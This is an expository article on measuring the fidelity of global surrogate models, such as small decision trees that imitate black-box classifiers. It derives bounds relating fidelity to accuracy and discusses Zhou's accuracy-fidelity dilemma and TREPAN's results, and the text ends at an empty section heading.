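# Fidelity of global surrogate models and the accuracy of the models they explain

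## What a global surrogate is and how its fidelity is measured

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one, called the explained model or black box. Many of the most accurate machine learning models, such as large neural networks or ensembles of several hundred decision trees, compute their outputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model. To build a surrogate, an analyst runs the explained model on many inputs, records its outputs, and fits a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a linear formula to them. People then read the surrogate instead of the explained model. A global surrogate should imitate the explained model across all the inputs it is likely to receive, while a local surrogate covers only inputs close to a single case.

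Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the explained model, and accuracy is how closely either model's outputs match the truth. A tree that perfectly copies an inaccurate model has high fidelity but low accuracy.

A bank might use an ensemble of 500 decision trees to approve or refuse loan applications based on income, debts, repayment history and twenty other features. The bank's risk officers want to know what drives the refusals, so an analyst fits a single tree of depth three to the ensemble's decisions. This tree applies at most three yes-or-no tests to any applicant, has at most eight leaves with one decision in each, and fits on half a page.

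Each possible applicant corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per feature. A model's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from approval to refusal. The ensemble's boundary may be very complex. Each question in the small tree compares one feature with one threshold, so the tree's boundary consists of a few flat pieces, each perpendicular to one axis. The share of applicants who fall between the two boundaries is exactly the share on which the models disagree.

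*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) did much the same with public credit-card records, using a depth-three tree as the surrogate for a boosted ensemble that estimates each customer's probability of default. The tree gave the lowest estimates to customers whose latest repayment was on time and whose second most recent payment was at least NT$4,747.5. Surrogates are built to produce statements like this, but whether to believe this one as a description of the ensemble depends on the tree's fidelity.

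### The procedure

The recipe is short. Politecnico di Torino's *XAI 04 posthoc global* (2024), a set of lecture slides, follows the account in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. With the scoring step tightened, it runs like this:

1. Choose a set of inputs. They can be the ones that trained the explained model, or new ones from the same distribution.
2. Run the explained model on each input and keep its prediction as the label. The true outcomes drop out at this point.
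3. Pick a readable type of model and fit it to the inputs and their new labels.
4. Run both models on held-out data, meaning inputs that trained neither of them, and compare the outputs.
5. Read the surrogate, with as much confidence as the score allows.

None of this requires looking inside the explained model. The analyst only has to be able to run it, though even that may not be possible. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti and colleagues (2018) distinguish between being able to query the black box at will and having only a fixed record of its past decisions. They don't pursue the distinction, for lack of literature, but it makes a large difference to how well a surrogate can do.

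### Scoring classifications and scoring numbers

Write $f$ for the explained model, $g$ for the surrogate and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the held-out inputs. For classification, fidelity is the share of equal predictions:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two predictions are equal and 0 when they differ. If the tree and the bank's ensemble give the same answer on 910 of 1,000 held-out applications, fidelity is 0.91. As Guidotti and colleagues point out, this is the ordinary accuracy calculation with the black box's predictions in place of the true labels. The ensemble might be right on 840 of those applications and the tree on 810, but the formula uses neither number. The accuracies do limit what fidelity can be, as the next section explains. Eshbaugh (2025), in *"Faithful to What?"*, describes fidelity as alignment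 with a learned model, whereas accuracy depends on alignment with the signal in the data.

When the outputs are numbers, the usual measure is R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \left(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i)-\bar f\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the mean of the explained model's predictions. The fraction compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a surrogate that always outputs this mean. Suppose the ensemble gives five applicants default probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and the tree gives them 0.15, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.45. The squared errors add up to 0.01 and the squared distances from the mean to 0.10, so R² is 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.90. In Hall's credit-card case, R² was 0.86, with a typical error of 0.08 on the probability scale. In *When stakes are high*, Henckaerts and colleagues (2020) fitted surrogates to boosted ensembles on six insurance datasets,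 and their best type of surrogate, a generalized linear model, averaged 0.90.

The two measures can give different results for the same surrogate. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above a cut-off probability. With the cut-off at 0.35, the tree in the five-applicant example makes the same decision as the ensemble every time. With the cut-off at 0.42, they decide differently on the fourth applicant, so agreement falls to 80% while R² stays at 0.90. A fidelity score therefore describes one output of the explained model, and a report of the score should name that output.

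Many other measures are in use. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) keeps an online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, which lists 34 works under this heading. Their measures include mean squared error, correlation and several kinds of distance. These measures are not interchangeable. For example, a surrogate whose predictions are all exactly half the ensemble's correlates perfectly with the ensemble, but its R² is below 1.

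### When one class dominates

Suppose the bank's model refuses only 50 of the 1,000 applicants. A tree consisting of a single leaf that approves everybody agrees with the model on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%. But the tree contains no information about why the model refuses anyone, which is what the risk officers wanted to know.

A tree that refuses 60 applicants, 40 of whom the model also refuses, disagrees with the model on 30 people (20 whom only the tree refuses and 10 whom only the model refuses). Its fidelity is 97%, which is only two points higher than that of a useless explanation, even though the tree is a fairly good one.

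The F1 score pulls them apart. It ignores the applicants whom both models approve:

$$F_1=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

In this formula, $a$ is the number of applicants both models refuse, $b$ the number only the surrogate refuses, and $c$ the number only the explained model refuses. The single leaf scores 0, and the other tree scores 80/110, or 0.73. F1 has to be computed for the rare class, because the single leaf would score 0.97 if approvals were the class of interest. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses F1 to measure fidelity on two-class problems, including a diabetes dataset in which only 11.8% of patients have the disease.

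A simpler remedy is to report fidelity separately for each class. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) gives the surrogate's true-positive and true-negative rates against the black box. The better of the two loan trees reproduces 80% of the black box's refusals and 98% of its approvals, figures a risk officer can understand without knowing what F1 is.

Published fidelities often need this sort of correction to be informative. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, fitted three-level trees to four models that predict from the Adult census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The trees' fidelities ranged from 0.856 to 0.895. The models had accuracies of 0.84 to 0.87 but F1 scores of only 0.66 to 0.72. If the models predict a high income about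 as often as one occurs, these figures imply that they do so for roughly 22 or 23% of people. A surrogate that answers "low income" for everyone would then have a fidelity of about 0.77. The trees beat that by 8 to 11 points, which is a real gain but much smaller than "nearly 90%" suggests.

Imbalance in the explained model's predictions inflates the agreement. Predictions are usually imbalanced when the true labels are, but they need not be. Bastani and colleagues balanced their training set before fitting the diabetes model, and a model trained that way can flag far more than 11.8% of patients. *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a visual tool built on surrogates, warns that overall agreement may be inadequate when some errors are more serious than others, a problem that F1 only partly addresses. If a wrongly approved loan costs the bank ten times as much as a wrongly refused one, the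 risk officers will care much more about some disagreements than others, but plain agreement counts them all equally.

### Why the test inputs must be new to both models

The inputs that trained a surrogate are unsuitable for scoring it, because a tree grown deep enough gives each training application its own leaf and matches the ensemble on all of them, even if the two disagree on other applications. Even so, the definition in Bodria and colleagues (2021), *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, compares the two models on the instances that trained the surrogate, which gives a training score. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, formally distinguish fidelity on a finite set of examples from probabilistic fidelity, the chance that the models agree on an input drawn from the whole distribution.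 A reader of the surrogate wants to know the second, and a fresh random sample estimates it well. For example, 91% agreement on 1,000 new applications has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way.

Fitting and testing a surrogate on the explained model's own training inputs causes a subtler problem. Suppose the bank's ensemble has overfitted, so that it returns the recorded outcome for nearly every applicant in its training data, even flukes such as the well-paid engineer who defaulted after an accident. A tree fitted to the ensemble's answers for those applicants is almost the same as one fitted to the recorded outcomes, and its fidelity on them is almost the same as its accuracy. The ensemble therefore has little effect on either the tree or its fidelity score. But the bank wanted to explain how the ensemble behaves on new applicants, for whom it may be wrong one time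 in five.

Fidelity measured on the training records may be too low, because a small tree cannot reproduce isolated flukes in the ensemble's predictions. It may also be too high, if those predictions vary more erratically between the training points than at them.

Clean test inputs are easy to get because measuring fidelity doesn't require true labels. A lender can use last month's loan applications even though nobody yet knows who will repay. Bastani and colleagues take the explained model's original test set and relabel it with the model's own predictions, which satisfies both conditions. Hall's procedure is a little looser. He trained and scored the surrogate by cross-validation on the 30% of records he had held out from the ensemble's training. Those records were not entirely new to the ensemble, because it had used them to decide when to stop training, but the effect of this leak is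 probably small.

### Surrogate overfitting and underfitting

A surrogate underfits when it is too simple to match the model's decision boundary, so its fidelity is low even on its own training inputs. A depth-three tree, for example, can divide applicants into at most eight boxes. If the ensemble's boundary runs diagonally, say because it weighs debt against income, the tree has to approximate it with a few horizontal and vertical segments. A bigger tree will help, but more data will not. In a two-dimensional toy example, Poyiadzi and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.92 with a tree of depth five and seven leaves. Whether the remaining 8% justifies a tree that is harder to read depends on who has to read it.

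A surrogate overfits when its high fidelity on the training inputs does not carry over to held-out data. A tree that matches the ensemble on 98% of its training applications and 84% of new ones has overfitted. One that scores 85% and 84% has underfitted, and the analyst could not distinguish the two cases from the held-out score alone. Hall recommends this kind of comparison, between cross-validated and ordinary training error, to check how stable a surrogate tree is.

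This is like over- and underfitting in any model, except that the labels differ. An ordinary model learns from recorded outcomes, which contain noise because two identical applicants may fare differently. A surrogate learns from the outputs of the explained model. Unless that model randomises, a fixed version of it produces the same output for identical applicants, so the labels contain no noise relative to the target. A surrogate therefore overfits to which inputs happened to be in the sample and the gaps between them.

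A faithful surrogate should therefore reproduce the explained model's mistakes, including any false pattern the ensemble has learned about engineers. A surrogate that omits such a pattern may well be more accurate about loans, but it describes the ensemble less accurately.

The labels are also nearly free. An analyst who can query the explained model can invent plausible applicants and ask for as many answers as the computing budget allows. Bastani and colleagues direct such queries to the parts of the tree that are short of data, specifically to prevent overfitting. How many are enough depends on the size of the tree. The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Ozaki and colleagues apply to surrogates, supplies a classical bound. Suppose a tree matches the explained model on every one of $m$ randomly drawn inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its fidelity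 over the whole distribution is then at least $1-\varepsilon$, provided that

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

where $|H|$ is the number of different trees the fitting procedure could have produced. Allow 100 possible questions at each branching point, and ask for 95% fidelity with 95% confidence. A depth-three tree then needs about 820 queries, and a full tree of depth ten about 108,000. These figures are safe upper estimates, and in practice far fewer may do. The bound also assumes a perfect match on the sample, which a small tree seldom achieves against a complicated model. Ozaki and colleagues therefore propose a version for trees that miss a limited number of the sampled inputs.

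An analyst who has only a fixed file of past decisions can't use any of this, and has to keep the tree small enough for the amount of data in the file.

### What the explained model's accuracy decides

Molnar points out that the black box's performance plays no part in training the surrogate. The training doesn't use the true outcomes, so it runs the same way whether the bank's ensemble is excellent or barely better than chance. The analyst's interpretation of the tree is valid in both cases because it describes the ensemble, not the borrowers. But Molnar adds that if the ensemble is bad, the interpretation becomes irrelevant because the ensemble itself is irrelevant. He also admits that nobody knows the cut-off for an acceptable R², and mentions 50%, 80% and 99% as possibilities without choosing one.

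Molnar's word "irrelevant" seems too strong for one common use of surrogates, finding faults in a model. Bastani and colleagues extract trees so that data scientists can do this, and the diabetes model they explain has an F1 of just 0.24 against the true diagnoses. Someone deciding whether to repair or retire such a model has good reason to want a faithful picture of it. But Molnar is right for anyone who hopes to learn from the tree what raises the risk of diabetes.

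## What accuracy alone implies about fidelity

An analyst can compute fidelity without true labels, but the accuracies of the explained model and the surrogate limit the values it can take. From now on, $a$ is the accuracy of the explained model, $s$ is the accuracy of the surrogate, and $f$ is the fidelity, no longer the explained model. All three are fractions of the same set of held-out inputs.

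### Bounds on the three numbers

The bank's ensemble was right on 840 of 1,000 held-out applications, and the tree agreed with it on 910. These two figures limit how accurate the tree can be, even before anyone compares it with the true outcomes. In the worst case, the ensemble was right on all 90 applications where the two disagreed, so the tree is right on only 750. In the best case, the ensemble was wrong on all 90, so the tree is right on those and repeats only the ensemble's other 70 errors, which makes it right on 930. The tree's accuracy must therefore be between 0.75 and 0.93, and it is actually 0.81.

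The same reasoning works for any $a$ and $f$:

$$a+f-1\ \le\ s\ \le\ 1-|a-f|$$

The absolute value is needed because the surrogate can disagree with the explained model on more inputs than the explained model gets wrong. In that case $a$ is larger than $f$, and for a share of at least $a-f$ of the inputs, the explained model is right and the surrogate disagrees with it, so the surrogate is wrong.

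Rearranging the inequalities gives the range of fidelity when both accuracies are known:

$$a+s-1\ \le\ f\ \le\ 1-|a-s|$$

For the bank, with accuracies of 0.84 and 0.81, fidelity could be anything from 0.65 to 0.97. These bounds hold for any number of classes. With two classes, the lower bound becomes $|a+s-1|$, as Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) derive in *Beyond accuracy*. This differs from the general bound only if the two accuracies add up to less than 1.

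The range of possible fidelity narrows as the models become more accurate. Two models that are each 70% accurate can agree on as few as 40% of inputs, while two that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90%. If the second pair has a fidelity of 0.90, the minimum, the two models are never wrong on the same input. If the explained model is perfect, the bounds meet and fidelity equals the surrogate's accuracy, so explaining the model with a small tree is exactly as hard as solving the original task with one.

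### Correct predictions and errors

With two classes, the three numbers also determine how well the surrogate does on the explained model's correct predictions and on its errors. Let $x$ be the share of inputs on which both models are right. The explained model alone is right on $a-x$ and the surrogate alone on $s-x$, which leaves $1-a-s+x$ on which both are wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer, so the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

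$$f=x+(1-a-s+x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{s+a+f-1}{2}$$

Dividing each kind of agreement by the share of inputs it could have covered gives

$$\text{fidelity on correct predictions}=\frac{s+a+f-1}{2a}$$

$$\text{fidelity on errors}=\frac{f-s+1-a}{2(1-a)}$$

In the bank's case, the tree reproduces 780 of the ensemble's 840 correct decisions (93%) and 130 of its 160 errors (81%).

Call these two rates $c$ and $e$. Overall fidelity is their weighted average:

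$$f=a\,c+(1-a)\,e=e+a\,(c-e)$$

If $c$ and $e$ stay fixed, fidelity rises with the explained model's accuracy whenever $c$ is larger than $e$, meaning that the model's errors are harder to imitate than its correct predictions. The effect is small if the two rates are close. With the bank's rates, raising the ensemble's accuracy from 0.84 to 0.94 would lift fidelity only from 0.91 to 0.92. With $c=0.95$ and $e=0.40$, raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.95 would lift fidelity from about 0.79 to 0.92, even though the surrogate would be no better at imitating either correct predictions or errors.

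An ensemble's errors are often harder to imitate than its correct decisions because many errors are isolated. A small tree can reproduce the broad pattern behind most correct decisions, but not a few hundred unrelated errors. Some errors, however, are very easy to imitate. If the ensemble wrongly refuses almost everybody under 25, a single split on age reproduces those errors. Fixing that fault makes the ensemble more accurate but may lower fidelity.

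The assumption that $c$ and $e$ stay fixed is also strong. A model becomes more accurate by changing its decision boundary, and the new boundary may be easier or harder for the surrogate to approximate. The formula therefore gives only the effect of the change in accuracy itself, and any effect of changes in $c$ and $e$ has to be measured by experiment.

With three or more classes, both models can be wrong and still disagree, so an analyst has to count the shared errors directly, which requires true labels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites work by Moradi and Samwald that measures fidelity separately for each class, defined by either the true labels or the black box's predictions. Neither definition alone isolates the black box's errors. For example, the people who default include some whom the ensemble judged correctly. Grouping cases by both true label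 and prediction isolates the errors and separates wrong approvals from wrong refusals.

### Agreement that two accurate models show anyway

Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if neither has anything to do with the other. If their errors fall independently, a two-class pair agrees on a share

$$b=as+(1-a)(1-s)$$

of inputs. The first term is the chance that both are right and the second the chance that both are wrong. This baseline agreement is 0.58 for two models with accuracies of 0.70, 0.82 at 0.90, and 0.905 at 0.95. A fidelity of 0.90 would be strong evidence of a connection between the first two models and none at all between the last two.

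Geirhos and colleagues subtract the baseline and divide by the room above it:

$$\kappa=\frac{f-b}{1-b}$$

The score is 0 when the models agree exactly as often as independent errors would make them agree, and 1 when they agree on everything. It is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong, so it measures whether the two models make errors on the same inputs. Geirhos and colleagues call it error consistency, and devised it to find out whether people and image classifiers misclassify the same images. For the bank's two models, $b$ is 0.71 and $\kappa$ is 0.69. The numerator of $\kappa$ is twice the covariance between the two models' correctness, an identity that *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses to compare vision models with people.

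Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the score a more intuitive meaning. They treat the second model as if it copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of inputs and errs independently on the rest. $\kappa$ is exactly the share copied if the two accuracies are equal, but calculating the share requires a correction factor if they differ. By this calculation, the bank's tree copies the ensemble on 74% of applicants. The tree doesn't actually work this way, but 74% is a more cautious description of it than a fidelity of 91%.

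Two models can have a positive $\kappa$ without either having imitated the other, because some inputs are hard for almost any model and produce shared errors. Geirhos and colleagues found a $\kappa$ of 0.793 between two image networks of quite different design, neither of which was trained on the other's outputs. By comparison, $\kappa$ was 0.331 between people on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and only 0.068 between people and a standard network. A surrogate's agreement with some other model of similar accuracy that it never imitated is therefore a stricter baseline than independence.

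Even with the correction, the score still depends on accuracy. As Klein and colleagues point out, two models with very different accuracies cannot have a high $\kappa$. Suppose the explained model has an accuracy of 0.95, and a surrogate with an accuracy of 0.80 repeats all of the model's errors and adds some of its own. Fidelity is 0.85, the highest possible with these accuracies, but $\kappa$ is only 0.35. If exactly one of the two models is perfect, $\kappa$ is always 0, and if both are, it is undefined. So for a surrogate of fixed accuracy, $\kappa$ may fall just because the explained model has improved.

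The correction doesn't deal with unbalanced classes either. The single leaf that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% because the model refuses only 50 of 1,000 applicants. If 80 of the 1,000 would default, and the model refuses 35 of them, its accuracy is 0.94 and the leaf's is 0.92. $\kappa$ is then 0.62, which looks respectable even though the explanation is useless. It is this high because the leaf and the model both miss the same 45 defaulters. Cohen's kappa is 0 for the leaf when computed on the predictions themselves rather than on whether they are right.

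Estimating $\kappa$ precisely also takes many trials. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and they recommend at least 1,000. They also recommend tasks on which accuracy is around 75% and at most 90%. Someone comparing image classifiers can lower accuracy by choosing harder images, but a bank explaining a model that is 97% accurate on its real applicants can't replace them with harder cases.

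### One threshold and four models

A small artificial example separates accuracy from the shape of the boundary. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true label is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below it, except in four bands of width 0.05, starting at 0.10, 0.30, 0.65 and 0.85, where the label is flipped. The surrogate is a single threshold at 0.5, which is wrong only inside the bands, so its accuracy is always 0.80.

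This surrogate might have to explain any of four models. The first has learned only the threshold. The second has also learned two of the four bands, and the third has learned the threshold and all four bands. The fourth has learned none of the real bands but incorrectly flips its prediction in four other bands of the same width, starting at 0.20, 0.37, 0.58 and 0.75.

| Explained model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity on correct predictions | Fidelity on errors | $\kappa$ |
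|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two real bands | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Four real bands | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | no errors | 0.00 |
| Four wrong bands | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

From the first model to the third, each gain in accuracy comes with an equal loss of fidelity. The surrogate captures everything the first model does, but the later ones have learned real exceptions that a single threshold cannot express. Replacing the fourth model with the first raises both accuracy, from 0.60 to 0.80, and fidelity, from 0.80 to 1.00, because the change removes false exceptions. A model that started with the wrong bands, dropped them and then learned the right ones would become steadily more accurate while the surrogate's fidelity to it rose and then fell.

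The perfect model and the poor one have the same fidelity, 0.80, because each departs from the threshold on a fifth of the inputs. Fidelity does not depend on whether those departures are correct. If the poor model's bands were the real ones, the two models would swap accuracies, but their fidelities would not change. Splitting the predictions into correct ones and errors does distinguish the models, because the surrogate fails to reproduce correct predictions of the perfect model but only errors of the poor one. $\kappa$ is less helpful, since it is zero for any perfect model, whatever the surrogate.

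In both cases the surrogate underfits. The threshold at 0.5 is already the best single threshold for each of the four models, so more data wouldn't improve it. A tree with ten leaves could copy either banded model exactly, and one with six leaves could copy the model that learned two bands. But fitting either tree takes enough queries to land in every band. Twenty random queries miss any given band 36% of the time, and a hundred miss it 0.6% of the time. A tree that missed a band would match the explained model on all its training inputs and still disagree with it on about 5% of new ones.

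### Zhou's dilemma

Research on rule extraction, which turns a trained neural network into readable if-then rules, ran into this tension long ago. Some methods use the network's internal units, while others treat the network as a black box. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* takes the second approach, using queries to a network to grow a decision tree. For years researchers judged the results by four criteria that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle set out in 1995: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether repeated training yields rules that give the same answers) and comprehensibility.

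Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, objected that two of the four criteria, fidelity and accuracy, can conflict. A method he helped develop could be set to produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, and the four criteria gave users no basis for choosing between them. He defines both terms in the usual way: fidelity is the share of test examples on which the rules agree with the model they explain, and accuracy is the share they classify correctly.

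Zhou then adds to the test set an example that the network gets wrong, and supposes that the rules can still be modified to handle it. They can give the network's answer, which lowers their accuracy, or the correct answer, which lowers their fidelity. For the bank, the example might be a nurse whom the ensemble refuses although she would have repaid. A tree that also refuses her matches the ensemble but is wrong about her. Zhou notes that several researchers had extracted rules that generalized better than the networks they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's level.

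The argument is sound, but it applies only to the network's errors. Where the network is right, matching it improves fidelity and accuracy together. With two classes, each input that the explained model gets wrong adds exactly one success to the surrogate's combined total, as either a match or a correct answer. Each input that it gets right adds two or none. It follows that

$$s+f\ \le\ 1+a$$

and a surrogate has to trade accuracy against fidelity only when it has reached this limit. The bank's tree has not. Its accuracy and fidelity add up to 1.72, against a limit of 1.84, because it is wrong about 60 applicants whom the ensemble judges correctly. If the analyst could fix those 60 without disturbing the rest, accuracy would rise to 0.87 and fidelity to 0.97. A tree of limited size may meet the trade-off sooner, though, if a question spent on the ensemble's errors is no longer available for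 its correct decisions.

Under this limit, the conflict affects at most a share $1-a$ of inputs, so it shrinks as the explained model becomes more accurate and disappears for a perfect model with one correct answer per input. Fidelity can still be low in that case, as the model with four real bands shows.

In a footnote, Zhou suggests that the dilemma depends on the amount of training data, the complexity of the task and the complexity of the network. He calls this a heuristic belief and leaves it for future work. The first two factors are plausible, because scarce data and hard tasks leave a network with more errors, and therefore with more inputs on which the two aims compete. But a complex network may have a complicated boundary, which can lower fidelity on correct predictions and errors alike. That may make a surrogate worse at both aims without creating a dilemma.

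Zhou proposes choosing between accuracy and fidelity according to what the rules are for. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to build an accurate, readable system, and the network is merely a tool for building it, so the rules should be judged on accuracy rather than fidelity. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand the network, so only fidelity matters. Rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable in this second case because they misrepresent how the network behaves. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) still sorts methods by these two tasks.

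### Agents

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, applies Zhou's argument to agents, systems that choose one action after another in a changing environment. He thinks many researchers still try to serve both goals at once, though there is no coherent halfway point between them. By his account, the conflict disappears only if the black box is a perfect and unique solution to its task. Uniqueness matters because two perfect agents can act differently. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, a readable controller that always goes left may drive perfectly but never match a perfect black box that goes right.

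An agent's actions have no true labels, so Bewley replaces accuracy with expected value, the total reward an agent can expect to collect. Fidelity has several measures, which differ in the situations used to compare the black box and the surrogate. The analyst can use the situations the black box encounters when it is in control, those the surrogate encounters when it is in control, or a selection that somebody finds interesting. The first two differ because a single different action can lead one agent into situations the other would never have reached. Bewley also lists the gap in value between the two agents, and the difference in how often they reach a given situation and take a given action there. If the surrogate is simple enough to read, improving one of these measures does not necessarily improve the others.

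A surrogate's fidelity and its performance on the task can differ widely. In experiments with simulated cars, Bewley and colleagues trained decision trees to copy driving policies. The largest trees matched the original on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Coppens and colleagues trained trees to imitate an agent that plays a Mario game. The trees' average reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and increasing their depth from six to seven brought no improvement.

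The bound $s\ge a+f-1$ gives no guarantee here, because it holds only when all three numbers are measured on the same inputs. A tree that differs from the original on one decision in a thousand, independently each time, has a 37% chance of matching it on a thousand decisions in a row. After the first difference, the tree may be in situations on which its 99.9% score was not measured. It is hard to tell from Bewley's summary how much this contributed to the crashes, since the medium-sized trees faced the same problem.

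### Whether choosing a goal removes the conflict

Choosing a goal settles the question Zhou started from. A bank that wants to replace its ensemble should take the more accurate tree, and one that wants to audit the ensemble should take the more faithful one. If it wants to do both, it can fit two trees. The discarded criterion is still useful after the choice, although both authors suggest otherwise.

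In the audit, suppose a second tree also agrees with the ensemble on 910 applicants but is right on 910 rather than 810. The two trees have equal fidelity, but the formula for fidelity on errors shows that the second reproduces only 80 of the ensemble's 160 errors, while the first reproduces 130. The first tree is therefore much better for risk officers looking for faults. At a given fidelity, higher surrogate accuracy is a bad sign. Zhou makes a similar point when he warns against rules that outperform the network, but the warning also applies to surrogates that are less accurate than the model they explain.

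An audit therefore needs some true labels, and it needs more of them when the model is more accurate. If a model makes 160 errors on 1,000 applicants, an estimated fidelity of 81% on those errors has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A model with an accuracy of 0.99 makes about ten errors per thousand applicants, too few to estimate precisely how well a surrogate reproduces them.

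Fidelity is useful even to someone who only wants an accurate replacement, because the bank can measure it before the true outcomes are known. If fidelity on last month's applications is 0.97 and the ensemble's accuracy is still 0.84, the tree's accuracy is at least 0.81. This lower bound holds only if the ensemble's accuracy has not fallen, and it drops by one percentage point for each point of fidelity lost. For models that predict numbers, high fidelity may be an even weaker sign of accuracy, as *Faithful to What?* reports for linear surrogates.

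Agreement on outputs isn't enough even for Zhou's second goal, understanding the network. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines the use of open language models to explain closed ones, finds that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement in attributions, meaning the parts of the input credited for each model's output. Similarly, if income and postcode are closely related among the bank's applicants, a tree that splits on postcode may agree almost perfectly with an ensemble that relies on income. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* describes how to check for this by comparing how the two models rank the features by importance. The bank could also test both models on high earners in poor districts, where their answers would differ.

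## Decision trees extracted from neural networks in four domains

The two-class formulas use only the two accuracies and the fidelity, so they also work on published averages. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik reported all three numbers for decision trees extracted from neural networks on four tasks. The trees agreed with the networks on 86 to 96% of test cases, and Craven and Shavlik considered them close approximations. But on the cases the networks got wrong, agreement ranged from about 40% to about 90%.

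### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, grows a tree from the root down, as ordinary tree-growing programs do, but takes its class labels from the network. The network serves as an oracle, which means TREPAN can submit any input and get back the network's predicted class. TREPAN first relabels the network's training examples with these predictions, then generates new inputs wherever it needs them.

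Suppose TREPAN is working on a node that only patients over 60 can reach. It draws an age above 60 and draws each of the other features at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. The network can then classify this artificial patient. Because TREPAN draws the features separately, it ignores any connection between them, so some of these patients may be quite unlike real ones.

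The tree has a size limit, so it matters which leaf TREPAN splits next. It picks the leaf $n$ with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(n)\times\left(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\right)$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and has a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. One that receives only 10% but has a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. Each score is the share of all inputs on which the tree and the network disagree at that leaf, and the scores of all the leaves add up to the tree's total disagreement.

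A split can be an m-of-n test, which checks whether at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold. For a heart patient, it might require at least two of age over 60, chest pain during exercise, and high cholesterol. A tree with one condition per node needs five nodes to express this test. Such tests suit neural networks because a unit in a network sums weighted evidence from many features, and an m-of-n test does roughly the same with equal weights. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one, as long as the test gets better at separating the network's classes.

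Ordinary decision-tree programs have less data for each split as they move down the tree. With a training set of 273 patients, they have an average of only 34 per node three levels down. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 inputs, real and generated, before choosing any split. Bastani and colleagues later took a similar approach.

TREPAN turns a node into a leaf once it is 95% confident that the network assigns at least 95% of the inputs there to one class. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, derives the number of inputs this takes, all of them in the same class:

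$$m=\frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $z=1.645$, the value for 95% confidence, the answer is 52. Growth also stops when the tree has 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a test), as many as a complete tree of depth four. Craven and Shavlik set this limit to keep the trees readable, although they knew that describing some networks faithfully might require a very large tree.

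### Four tasks

The heart task is to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients from 13 features. The voting task is to identify the party of each of 435 members of the US Congress from 15 of their votes. Craven and Shavlik left out a sixteenth vote, on freezing physicians' fees, to make the task harder. The other two tasks concern DNA. The first is to recognise promoters, the sites where a cell starts to copy a gene, among 468 sequences. The second is to recognise protein-coding stretches, with 20,000 examples.

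Each network had either no hidden layer or a single one with up to 40 units. Craven and Shavlik used 10-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into ten parts and tests models built from nine of them on the remaining part, repeating this for each part. For protein coding, they used four parts instead of ten. The test examples were never used to train the network or extract the tree.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Baseline agreement | Fidelity on correct predictions | Fidelity on errors |
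|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 72% | 95% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 81% | 90% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 87% | 95% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84% | 97% | 83% |

The last three columns were calculated for this report by applying the formulas for two classes to Craven and Shavlik's rounded averages in the first three. Rounding alone could shift the fidelity on errors by about one percentage point.

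### Looking for the network's mistakes in the tree

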